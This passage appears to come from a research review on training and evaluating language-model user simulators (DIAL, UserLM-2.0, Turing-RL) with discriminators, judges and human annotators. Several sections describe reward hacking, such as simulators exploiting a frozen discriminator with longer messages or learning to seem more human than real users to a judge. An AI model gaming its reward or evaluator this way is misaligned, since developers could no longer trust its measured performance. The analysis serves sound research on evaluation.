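| Another simulator | 53.8% | 67.3% | 76.2% | 90.1% | 74.0% |

Training made the simulators harder to detect, but the new discriminators were still right more than three-quarters of the time when given ten user messages.

The discriminators could also account for part of the fall in accuracy. Once a simulator loses its obvious faults, a new discriminator needs more examples to learn the remaining ones, but Zhu and colleagues trained all of theirs under identical conditions.

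Zhu and colleagues assessed the sessions with automated measures rather than human judges, which they list as a limitation. People might notice faults that the automated measures miss.

### Variety within a session

Fine-tuning had made the simulator's language less varied, and adversarial training restored much of the variety. Zhu and colleagues measured word entropy, which is higher when a session's words are spread over a larger vocabulary, the share of words in a session that are distinct, and the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct:

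| Source of the user's messages | Word entropy | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 6.60 | 0.483 | 0.861 |
| Fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions | 6.14 | 0.430 | 0.782 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 6.18 | 0.382 | 0.728 |
| After adversarial round 1 | 6.38 | 0.471 | 0.839 |
| After adversarial round 2 | 6.52 | 0.439 | 0.821 |
| After adversarial round 3 | 6.51 | 0.461 | 0.841 |

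As the training data grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, the simulator repeated itself more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, in which the model learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Three rounds of adversarial training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the simulator and real users on each measure.

The table reports averages of three measures, each computed on one session at a time, so it cannot show whether the simulator imitates a realistic range of people. A simulator that always imitated the same articulate user could match every figure for real users. The profiles and histories given to DIAL come from many real people, which provides some protection against this.

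### Predicting which chatbots have more problems

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulators could replace live users in finding chatbot faults. They ran each simulator against 14 chatbot configurations and had GPT-5 search the sessions for more than 35 kinds of issue, such as invalidating the user's feelings or stating something false. They then compared the issue rate (the share of chatbot messages with an issue) in simulated and real conversations. To compare the mix of issue types, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the mixes are identical.

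| Simulator | Correlation with real issue rates | KL divergence of issue types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 | 1.566 |
| Kimi-K2, prompted | 0.564 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| After adversarial round 1 | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After adversarial round 2 | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After adversarial round 3 | 0.781 | 0.148 |

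Fine-tuned simulators produced issue rates between 3.07% and 3.31%, close to the 3.02% in real conversations, while prompted simulators produced rates between 0.98% and 2.54%. GPT-5 considered the user's response when judging each chatbot message, so an overly agreeable simulated user could hide a bad reply. But the fine-tuned simulator was worse than prompted Llama at predicting which chatbots had more issues, and surpassed it only after adversarial training.

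With only fourteen chatbots, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.528 runs from about 0 to 0.83, and the one around 0.781 runs from 0.43 to 0.93. Every simulator talked to the same chatbots, so the comparison is probably more precise than this overlap implies, but it can't establish that round 2 predicted better than round 3. The KL divergence fell in every round, which suggests that round 3 was better. Pooling the fine-tuned simulator with its three successors gave a correlation of 0.801 and a divergence of 0.152, both close to the best result from any single simulator.

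The researchers also checked simulation against a recent A/B test, in which live users receive different versions of a product. For all three models, results moved in the same direction in simulation as in live use. With only three models, this agreement could easily be due to chance. The company can't share its users' conversations, so outside researchers can't repeat any of these tests.

### UserLM-2.0's combined reward

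Gul and colleagues had a broader aim for UserLM-2.0. Fine-tuned simulators sound fairly human but wander off the task or leave before they have said what they want, while prompted ones stay on task and sound artificial. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat and then trained it by reinforcement learning on a combined reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

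| Component | Possible values | How a conversation earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 or 1 | 1 unless the simulated user copies the task intent or an earlier message word for word, or starts writing as the assistant |
| Coverage | 0 to 1 | The share of the task's sub-goals that the user's messages convey, according to a language-model judge |
| Naturalness | 0 or 1 | 1 if the discriminator's probability of "real" is above 0.5 |
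| Termination | −0.2, 0 or 0.2 | 0.2 for ending after every sub-goal has come up, −0.2 for ending too early, 0 for never ending |

A simulated user who conveys three of four sub-goals, passes the discriminator and then leaves early earns 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. Failing the discriminator would reduce this to 0.55, so passing is worth as much as conveying the entire task.

To keep the simulator from earning coverage by reciting its instructions, it is shown only an abstract version of the task intent, while the coverage judge has the full list of sub-goals. Coverage rewards the simulated user for stating the task, whether or not the assistant completes it. Zhu and colleagues point out that rewarding task success encourages a simulator to be compliant, which hides the assistant's failures.

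About 12% of the real conversations also fail the quality check, perhaps because people sometimes paste the same message twice. A single verbatim repeat cancels the whole reward, so the simulator learns to avoid something real users may do.

Gul and colleagues used the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The simulator plays out the same task eight times, and training makes the conversations with rewards above the average of the eight more probable. The discriminator has 395 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the simulator, and receives the user's turns and the task intent. The researchers retrained it every 25 training steps, drawing half of its training data from the latest 25 steps and half from all earlier ones. DIAL trains its discriminators only on the latest simulator, so an old fault could return without the new discriminator having been trained on an example of it.

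### More complete, and closer to people on average

On measures of what users say and when, the finished simulator came close to real users. The table compares it with the version that had only been fine-tuned:

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Finished UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals conveyed | 76.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Conversations passing the quality check | 75.9% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
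| Sub-goals mentioned more than once | 40.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Turns that only repeat information | 31.8% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| Turns that convey no sub-goal | 18.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Median words per sub-goal | 54 | 59 | 34 |

Most of the gain was in completeness and staying on task. Reinforcement learning made the simulator slightly wordier. The fine-tuned version already repeated itself about as often as people do. Prompted models repeated themselves far more, mentioning 42% to 65% of sub-goals more than once.

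Gul and colleagues also measured how quickly users revealed their task in conversations of up to six turns. Real users conveyed 56% of the sub-goals in their first message, while two prompted models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, conveyed 70% to 77%. Of the simulators compared, UserLM-2.0 followed the human pattern most closely. It had conveyed 90% of the sub-goals by the end of the conversation, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned version and 68% for UserLM-8B.

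The researchers call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends with the end marker, conveys at least 80% of the sub-goals and passes the naturalness test. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% after fine-tuning alone and 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Its validity fell from 91% on tasks with one sub-goal to 13% on tasks with seven, while real users' validity never fell below 68%. On the simplest tasks, UserLM-2.0 scored higher than real users, who reached 88%. A simulator can't be more realistic than the people it imitates, so validity is better understood as a measure of how usable the conversations are.

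### What happened with other rewards

Gul and colleagues trained seven further versions of the simulator, counting the fine-tuned starting point, and scored them with the three discriminators described earlier: a specialist trained on the simulator in question, one trained on all simulators in the study, and the commercial detector Pangram. A conversation passes if any of the three gives it at least 50%.

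| Training | Specialist | General | Pangram | Pass rate | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| All rewards, discriminator retrained (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Discriminator frozen | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language-model judge, choice between real and simulated | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
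| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| No coverage or termination reward | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% | 19.0% |
| No termination reward | 1.8 | 8.5 | 68.7 | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% | 80.2% |

Training against a frozen discriminator clearly led to reward hacking. In early experiments, a simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers read conversations from the frozen-discriminator version in the table and found that it had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably passed. Newly trained discriminators identified it almost every time. Its pass rate was also far below that of the simulator trained without a naturalness reward (11.3% versus 42.0%), so training against a fixed discriminator made the simulator less realistic.

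Both language-model judges did similar damage. Gul and colleagues think naturalness is a property of a whole corpus, so a judge can hardly infer it from instructions or a few examples.

Removing coverage and termination from the reward produced the highest pass rate in the table, but only 30% of those conversations ended properly, so few were valid. This simulator still conveyed 89.8% of the sub-goals, even though it wasn't directly rewarded for them. The discriminator used in training is given the task intent. A model wrote that intent from the real conversation, so real conversations always fulfil it, and the discriminator probably learned to treat incomplete conversations as simulated.

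### A higher pass rate from a more detectable simulator

The full training raised the pass rate from 68.2% to 71.8%, but the specialist's score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the general discriminator's from 50.7 to 36.1, while only Pangram's rose. UserLM-2.0 is therefore easier to tell from people than the model it started as, according to the two measures trained on the simulators themselves. Gul and colleagues present the result as improving task performance without sacrificing naturalness.

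Both results can be true because a conversation needs to pass only one discriminator. The rule exists because each discriminator also rejects some real conversations, but it means a gain on Pangram can outweigh losses on the other two. If conversations also had to pass the specialist, the pass rate would be at most 18.8%, because no larger share could score 50 or more when the average is 9.4.

The simulator never trained against Pangram, so its higher score can't come from learning Pangram's particular weaknesses. However, Pangram's makers designed it to detect the prose of AI assistants, and Gul and colleagues gave it only the user turns up to the one that passed 100 words. It can confirm that a simulated user doesn't write like an assistant, but it would miss most faults that develop over a long conversation.

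Rewarding task completion explains part of the specialist's result. Without the naturalness reward, the remaining rewards lowered its score from 25.3 to 6.6, and training with all the rewards brought it only to 9.4. A simulator rewarded for conveying everything and then stopping may follow a recognisable routine, whereas people leave things out.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the version without coverage and termination rewards faced less direct pressure to complete the task and had an even lower specialist score, 2.7. Its Pangram score of 78.8 nearly matched that of real users. Training mostly against a discriminator seems to have produced messages that looked human to an outside detector but still had strong distinctive patterns. Variation between training runs could explain some of these gaps, although 2.7 and 25.3 are far apart.

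One likely source of the signature is a loss of variety. Like the simulator that always plays the same student, the trained simulator may repeat a few believable conversations. An outside detector that judges them one by one accepts them, but a specialist can learn to recognise them. Another possibility is that the simulator stayed slightly ahead of the discriminator. The discriminator was small, and the simulator had up to 25 steps to find its weaknesses before the next retraining. A newly trained specialist can learn to recognise whatever replaced the simulator's old faults. Both explanations may be true, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

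The averages for repetition and disclosure don't rule out either explanation. They closely matched those of real users, yet the specialist rated the same simulator's conversations only 9.4% likely to be human on average. For example, a simulator can repeat a third of its messages, as people do, but always at the same point in the conversation.

### DIAL's claim to prevent reward hacking

Zhu and colleagues chose their method to avoid the problem that the frozen discriminator produced. They argue that a simulator trained continuously against a fixed discriminator will eventually exploit it, and that constantly retraining the discriminator is expensive. DIAL instead collects preference pairs once per round and trains the simulator on that fixed set. They conclude that "the discrete iteration structure naturally prevents reward hacking".

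The structure limits the simulator's opportunity to exploit the discriminator, because within a round it trains only on messages it has already written and can't keep searching for stranger ones that score higher. But if the discriminator gives long messages higher scores for a bad reason, the pairs will contain that bias, and training on them will make the simulator more long-winded. The paper's limitations section describes the absence of exploitable artefacts in the discriminator's rewards as an assumption, which is more accurate than saying the method prevents exploitation.

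DIAL nevertheless has better evidence of real improvement than UserLM-2.0. Like UserLM-2.0's specialists, each of its discriminators was trained on the simulator it scored, but DIAL's became less accurate while the specialists became more accurate. DIAL's issue rates also moved closer to those in real conversations, and these were measured without a discriminator. Learning only to exploit the discriminators would not be expected to make a simulator better at predicting chatbot failures.

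The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two training methods. DIAL optimized only for realism, used a simulator almost nine times as large and gave it detailed user histories. Its discriminators also trained only on sessions from the latest simulator, while Gul and colleagues' discriminators trained partly on sessions from earlier ones. Researchers would have to train the same simulator both ways and score both versions with new discriminators of the same kind to find out whether preference training in rounds reduces reward hacking.

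### Why scoring one dialogue at a time favours typical users

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* makes the more general objection that scoring dialogues one at a time rewards typical ones and so reduces variety. Suppose 60% of real users are terse and 40% are talkative, and a simulator imitates both types perfectly but plays each half of the time. Although every conversation is realistic, the ideal discriminator gives the terse ones a 0.55 probability of being real (0.6 divided by 1.1) and the talkative ones 0.44 (0.4 divided by 0.9).

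UserLM-2.0's threshold of 0.5 would then give every terse conversation the full naturalness reward and every talkative one nothing. The simulator should become only slightly terser, but this reward would train it to stop playing talkative users entirely. DIAL's log-odds reward would differ less between the two, at 0.18 for a terse conversation and −0.22 for a talkative one, but without a limit on how far training may change the simulator, playing only terse users would still earn the highest average reward.

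Retraining the discriminator reverses the pressure on the simulator but may not remove it. Once every simulated user is terse, the new discriminator gives terse conversations a 0.38 probability of being real and talkative ones a probability of 1. The simulator could then shift to producing only talkative users, and stopping training at either extreme would leave it with one kind of user. Smaller steps between retrainings would help, as would including data from earlier stages in the discriminator's training, which Gul and colleagues do. A penalty for moving away from the previous simulator also helps, but theirs had a weight of only 0.001.

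The objection applies most strongly when the simulator chooses what kind of user to play. If the profile specifies a talkative person and the discriminator also receives the profile, as in DIAL, the discriminator can compare the conversation with those of similar people, so being terse is no longer a safe choice. Even then, talkative people differ from one another in ways no profile records, and the simulator could still make them all talk the same way.

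Developers can also reward variety directly. The persona search did this with its coverage score, which fell when real users had no similar persona. Developers could also adapt Lin and colleagues' method for image generators by showing the discriminator several conversations at once, all real or all simulated. A batch of five terse users would then count against the simulator, because five real users chosen at random would all be terse only 8% of the time. This makes it harder to assign the reward to individual conversations, since one score covers several of them, much as Li and colleagues' single score covered all the words in a reply.

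## Language-model judges and human judges compared with trained classifiers

Whether simulated users can be distinguished from real ones depends on the judge. Most results so far come from trained classifiers, but researchers also use human judges and language-model judges, which are prompted rather than trained to identify the human.

These judges differ mainly in the information they have about the simulator. A trained classifier has learned from many of the simulator's labelled conversations, so it can pick up, for example, that this simulator nearly always asks a question in its second message. A language-model judge can draw on general patterns in how people and AI systems write, but it usually has no labelled examples from the simulator. Human annotators usually lack such examples too, and they seldom find out which of their answers were right. Labelled examples can matter more than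 general knowledge, as the results for ConvApparel's Gemini model before and after training show.

Each judge's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance between simulated and real users. If the test has no leaks, the highest accuracy any judge achieves is therefore the best indication of how distinguishable the two groups are.

### A judge's rating as a reward

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Turing-RL, a method that uses a language-model judge to train simulators to imitate particular people rather than users in general. They used chats from PRISM and discussions from 14 Reddit forums. For each person, they set aside two to six earlier conversations as a history, which a model summarised as a short persona. The simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, uses the history, the persona and the current conversation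 to write some reasoning and then the person's next message.

The simulator was first fine-tuned on real messages and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it wrote four candidate replies at each point, and a much larger Qwen model compared each one with the person's real reply. This judge received the person's history, the conversation so far and the two replies in random order. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether the reply reacted to something in the conversation, whether this person might plausibly have wanted to say it, and whether the style and length fit. It then deducted points for copied text, speaking in the wrong role, attacking a claim nobody made, and sounding like an assistant.

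The difference between the two totals determines a rating *s* from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 means that the real reply is definitely the human one, 4 that the judge cannot tell, and 7 that the simulated reply is definitely the human one. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 1 gives a reward of 0, a tie gives 0.50, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because they saw reward hacking in early experiments, in which simulators learned to write replies that the judge rated as far more human than the real ones.

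The cap weakens that incentive without removing it, because a 5 still gets a higher reward than a 4. To get the full reward, the simulator has to seem slightly more human than the person it is imitating. With a cap at 4, a tie would have been enough for the full reward, although the simulator would still have gained from aiming slightly above a tie because the ratings are noisy.

The rating formula also penalizes obvious giveaways only lightly. It averages the four deductions and multiplies the result by three, so the largest possible deduction under one heading amounts to 0.75 points out of 3. According to the judge's instructions, a deduction that large means the reply is almost certainly not human. But if the two replies are otherwise equal, a gap of 0.75 produces a rating of 3, which only means that the real reply is more likely to be the human one, and the simulator still scores 0.33.

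A separate penalty discourages replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one. On chat, replies between 0.6 and 1.4 times the real length are not penalized. Outside that range, the penalty is the percentage by which the reply misses the nearer limit, multiplied by 0.40 for short replies and 0.20 for long ones, up to a maximum of 0.40. If the person wrote 20 words, the acceptable range is 12 to 28. A 6-word reply is 50% below the lower limit and loses 0.20. A 56-word reply is 100% above the upper limit and also loses 0.20. For Reddit, the range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.1 times the real length.

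This prevents the simulator from succeeding by writing much longer messages, which worked against UserLM-2.0's frozen discriminator. It also means that both a rule and the judge influence message length in Turing-RL, and length is one of the strongest cues in other studies.

### What people made of the replies

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies that user had written. Six people judged each of 100 pairs, which gave 600 judgements for every combination of simulator and dataset. The table shows how often they chose the simulated reply, with 95% margins:

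| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Rewarded for matching the real reply's content | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved on fine-tuning (p = 0.0095) but was no better than the simulator rewarded for matching content (p = 0.61). On chat, it had a higher win rate than both (p = 0.044 and p = 0.022), but neither difference would be significant after correcting for four comparisons. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit, where participants took about 73 seconds per judgement, compared with 51 for chat.

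Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the replies, using the same three criteria as the judge in training. It gave Turing-RL the highest ratings in both domains, with a larger lead on chat. Sonnet is a different model from the training judge, so this shows that the simulator had not merely learned the quirks of one Qwen model. It may still have learned to satisfy the shared criteria. The instructions name specific signs of AI writing, including overuse of dashes and semicolons, numbered plans and phrases such as "You're absolutely right". A simulator can avoid all of these and still have habits that the list omits.

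Wang and colleagues compared Sonnet's accuracy with the majority vote of about six people, for 50 users in each domain. Sonnet was generally more accurate, except on Turing-RL in chat, where the two did about equally well. Sonnet was therefore probably better than people at recognising the fine-tuned chat simulator, which people could not tell from real users.

The comparison somewhat favours Sonnet, because Wang and colleagues left out the cases it rated 4, while the human judges had to choose even when they had no idea. With only 50 users, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

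A transfer test ran the chat simulators on 100 users from MS-TOD, a set of dialogues in which users pursue practical tasks over several sessions. Sonnet gave the fine-tuned simulator an average rating of 3.27, the one rewarded for matching content 3.65, and Turing-RL 3.86. The order is the same as on chat, so at least some of what Turing-RL learned carries over to a different kind of conversation. But no people judged these replies, and the test did not measure whether the simulated users pursued their tasks to the end.

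### Chosen more often than the real user

If a simulator imitated people perfectly, judges would choose its replies as the human ones half of the time. On chat, they chose Turing-RL's replies 57% of the time, with an interval from 52% to 62%. The participants had noticed a difference between the simulator's replies and those of real users, but they misjudged which were human.

Reversing all the judges' answers would have made them right 57% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.07 by the formula that relates success on pairs to TV. The fine-tuned simulator's win rate of 0.49 on chat is closer to one half. By this test, reinforcement learning made the simulator more convincing but slightly easier to distinguish from real users.

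One possible reason is that real users are less coherent than people expect. In a chat example that Wang and colleagues discuss, the real user changes the subject, while all the models stay on the topic of the assistant's last answer. If this is common, participants who pick the reply that better fits the conversation will often pick the simulated one. The judge is instructed not to mark down a plausible change of topic, but the participants may not have been told this.

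The reward probably contributed too, since it is higher for a 5 than for a 4. Sonnet's ratings moved in the same direction as people's choices, and one version of Turing-RL averaged 4.26 on chat, slightly above a tie. A developer who keeps the simulator with the highest win rate would select for this kind of exaggeration, so a win rate close to one half is a better target.

### Why the same kind of reward failed for UserLM-2.0

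Gul and colleagues also tried language-model judges as a source of reward, and newly trained discriminators detected the resulting simulators more easily than the version trained with fine-tuning alone. The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Turing-RL's. Turing-RL's judge is given the person's earlier messages and the reply they actually wrote at the same point, so it can check whether they use capital letters, how blunt they are and whether they tend to ask follow-up questions. The judges for UserLM-2.0 had no such record.

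Turing-RL also writes only one message, at the end of a real conversation, so it cannot repeat itself over several turns or continue the conversation for too long. UserLM-2.0 had to produce whole conversations, where small errors can accumulate.

Gul and colleagues trained new discriminators on each finished simulator. Wang and colleagues used language-model judges and people, but did not test Turing-RL with a classifier trained on its replies. They acknowledge that the simulator may have learned to exploit its judge's blind spots. They cite the human results as partial reassurance, though these are less reassuring if people share those blind spots.

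One version of UserLM-2.0 nearly matched real users on Pangram, but its own specialist discriminator recognised it easily, so a new classifier might do much better at recognising simulated users. Turing-RL could have the same weakness because its judge stayed fixed throughout training. A simulator that always chose the safest follow-up question for each person could satisfy any judge that reads one pair at a time.

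The missing test would take fairly little work. Researchers could generate Turing-RL replies for a few hundred people, train a classifier to separate them from the real replies, and score it on different people. An accuracy near 50% would be much stronger evidence than the existing win rates, provided the classifier could detect a small planted difference. If accuracy reached 90%, the Turing-RL and UserLM-2.0 results would no longer seem to conflict.

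### Three studies that reported near-chance human accuracy

Other researchers have relied on human judges to show that their simulators are realistic. The table restates three of these results as the share of correct answers. The intervals assume independent judgements, and those for *TRACER* and *PersonaForge* were calculated for this report from the sample sizes.

| Study | What the annotators judged | Amount of evidence | Correct | 95% interval |
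|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Together* | Pairs of coding sessions | 312 judgements of 156 pairs | 54% | 48% to 60% |
| *TRACER* | Pairs of customer-service dialogues | 500 sessions | 49.5% | 45% to 54% |
| *PersonaForge* | Single transcripts of work with an AI agent | 32 transcripts, half of them real | about 52% | 34% to 69% |

All three intervals include 50%, but they exclude very different ranges of accuracy. If a developer would tolerate an accuracy of at most 55%, only *TRACER* meets that limit. The *PersonaForge* result is compatible with annotators being right two-thirds of the time.

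*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for coding agents built from recorded sessions with real programmers. After each of the agent's turns, a simulator decides whether to speak, based on an analysis of what the original programmer wanted and when they intervened. Four annotators compared simulated sessions with the original ones and picked the simulated user as real 46% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that people generally cannot tell the two apart.

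The reported interval is probably too narrow. It matches the standard formula for 312 independent judgements, but each pair received two judgements on average, and the 156 pairs came from only 52 tasks, each of which appeared with three different agents. If judgements for the same task tended to agree, the effective sample would be smaller. In the extreme case of 52 independent observations, the margin would be about 14 points either way.

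The annotators could also have missed differences in what the users asked for. Wu and colleagues measured how completely the simulator expressed the original programmer's requests, and the figure was between 72% and 74% for six of the seven agents. An annotator who notices an extra request in one session can't tell whether the simulator invented it or left it out of the other session without knowing what the programmer wanted. The simulator also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, and an annotator is unlikely to notice that interruptions are missing.

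*PersonaForge* has a different weakness, which is that it matched the transcripts for number of turns, so annotators could not detect differences in session length. In the real sessions analysed, users who sent more than one message sent 25.8 on average, and the simulated sessions kept for training averaged 9.3. Some of that gap may come from different tasks, since half of the real sessions came from public collections of coding and computer-use sessions, while the simulated ones began with requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

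The researchers also filtered the simulated training data by removing sessions with repetitive loops and checking messages of more than 1,500 characters for signs that the simulated user had started doing the assistant's job. They estimate that the filters removed roughly a quarter of generated sessions. If the transcripts in the human study came from the filtered set, the result applies to the simulator together with its filters, and anyone who runs the simulator live will encounter failures that the annotators never read.

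*TRACER* has the largest sample, and its results for other simulators show that the annotators could find differences. They were right 61.8% of the time against the version that had only been fine-tuned, and nearly always right against general-purpose models.

Even so, the result for the fine-tuned version suggests that the annotators overlooked a simple clue, whether the customer left contact details. The dialogues are between customers and merchants, and a conversation counts as a success for the merchant if the customer leaves these details. About 51% of real customers did, but only 12% of those played by the fine-tuned simulator. If the 500 sampled sessions were typical of the test set, an annotator who always picked the customer who left contact details as the real one, and guessed when both or neither did, would have been right about 69.5% of the time, compared with the 61.8% that the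 annotators achieved.

A customer who leaves no contact details is believable. Real and simulated customers differ here only in how often they leave none, which an annotator reading one pair after another cannot know. A trained classifier learns these proportions from its labeled examples.

Customers in *TRACER*'s finished simulator left contact details in 50.5% of sessions, so it no longer has this flaw. But in about a fifth of sessions, the simulated customer decided differently from the real customer whose profile it was given. Both decisions look plausible to an annotator, so success in the human test doesn't show that the simulator can predict what a particular customer will do.

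### Two automatic scores for the same simulators

Few studies apply different kinds of judge to the same simulators. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, did so for simulated shop and airline customers, using 483 human conversations as the reference. Their own method, CUE, converts a recorded session into a list of numbers that represents how the user behaves, then decodes it into instructions for a prompted simulator. They compared it with four other methods:

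- the evolved personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*
- RealUserSim, which extracts a detailed persona from a real conversation
- USP, a model trained to follow profiles inferred from conversations
- UserLM-8B, which receives no information about the individual user

One of the two naturalness scores comes from the 19-feature random forest in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. That forest was trained to separate people from a default simulator, so a high score means that the simulated user lacks the default simulator's habits. The score shouldn't be read as the literal probability that the user is human.

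The other score, where lower is better, comes from a language model that compares a real conversation with a simulated one. The simulators without personas scored between 0.38 and 0.44, and Kantharuban and Mueller describe them as nearly always distinguishable. This is consistent with the score being the distance between the judge's success rate and one half, in which case 0.44 would mean the judge was right 94% of the time. Such a measure would give the same score to a simulator that wins 57% of comparisons and one that wins 43%, so it would not reward the exaggeration that Turing-RL showed on chat.

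| Underlying model | Simulator | Forest's score (higher is better) | Judge's distance from chance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Evolved personas | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Evolved personas | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 0.28 | 0.32 |
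| Llama 3.1 8B | Evolved personas | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Own trained model | UserLM-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Own trained model | USP | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The forest and the language-model judge mostly agree on the prompted simulators. They rank them in the same order with GPT-5.4 Mini, and with Gemini they differ only on the order of the top two. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the forest favours the evolved personas, because the program that produced them was optimised on the same features the forest uses. The language-model judge was not used in that optimisation, yet it also rates the evolved personas as far more natural than simulators without personas. The improvement therefore does not come only from the shared features, though the forest probably exaggerates it.

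The two scores for UserLM-8B differ sharply. The forest rates it above the evolved personas on Llama, but the judge could apparently identify it about 91% of the time, almost as often as a simulator with no persona. The likely explanation is the same as for ConvApparel's transfer results. UserLM-8B learned from real messages and doesn't write long, polite paragraphs, so it lacks the habits that the forest's features capture. A language-model judge can detect other faults that word counts and phrase matching would hardly reveal, such as a customer drifting away from their own request.

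Kantharuban and Mueller found similar disagreement between two measures of mimicry, which is how closely a simulated session resembles that of the person it is based on. One measure compares embeddings designed to recognise an author's style, and the other has a language model rate the similarity on five dimensions. With Gemini, the evolved personas scored 0.29 on the first measure, close to the best result of 0.30, but 0.05 on the second, the worst of the four methods.

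The evolved personas receive only the task and no information about the person, so their high style score can't come from imitating an individual. They probably score well because many real customers also write terse, lowercase messages. To check that the measures respond to individuals, Kantharuban and Mueller gave CUE's simulators the encoded sessions of the wrong people. The style score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and the language model's rating from 0.38 to 0.21. Both measures therefore depend to some extent on resemblance to the particular person, but most of the style score remains when the simulator imitates somebody else.

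## Whether passing the test implies behavioural fidelity

Suppose that a discriminator does no better than guessing against a simulator, and a developer concludes that the simulator can replace real users. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

- The discriminator would find any difference that matters.
- The reference corpus represents the users of interest.
- The result holds for assistants unlike those in the logs.
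- It holds for conversations longer than those tested.
- Differences that the discriminator missed do not change the outcome of the assistant's test.

### What near-chance accuracy guarantees

The main reason to trust a discriminator is that researchers don't have to tell it which differences to look for. If the total variation distance between real and simulated conversations with an assistant is 0.10, the frequency of any event differs between the two sets by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies to every assistant failure that a transcript reveals, including kinds that no researcher has thought of.

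But an error of 10 points is large when failures are rare. A tolerance of 55% accuracy corresponds to a distance of 0.10 even if the discriminator is as good as possible, so an assistant that fails 3% of simulated users could fail up to 13% of real ones. Simulation could also underestimate one assistant's failure rate and overestimate another's, which would make a comparison between them wrong by up to 20 points. Most undetected differences would do much less harm. But in the earlier example of customers who give a wrong order number, a difference that raised the discriminator's accuracy to only 52% tripled the assistant's failure rate.

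The guarantee also fails if a better discriminator would have found more differences, which is the reason for the check with planted faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied that check to other ways of evaluating simulators. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and design assets, and replayed them with a language model playing each original user from a profile. They then repeated the replays with ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent.

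Sets of evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of the ten faults. One set came from *SWE-Together*, whose simulated users had seemed real to the annotators Wu and colleagues recruited. No set detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The sets' combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work than for normal ones.

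These methods measure things like message similarity and consistency with the user's instructions, so a discriminator trained on each faulty simulator might do better. Zhou and colleagues built their own evaluation suite, which detected all ten faults, though they designed it after seeing what the other methods missed. In one test, they set the threshold to accept only 5% of session groups in which users approve broken work. Their measure of the mix of users' actions accepted every normal group, while the best earlier method accepted 26%. This fault is therefore easy to detect by comparing users' actions.

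### Other people, other assistants and longer conversations

A company can make its reference corpus fairly representative by using its own recent logs. Outside researchers usually have to rely on public logs, which some evidence suggests are good enough for certain purposes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset, were weaker than those from OpenAI's own logs but still informative.

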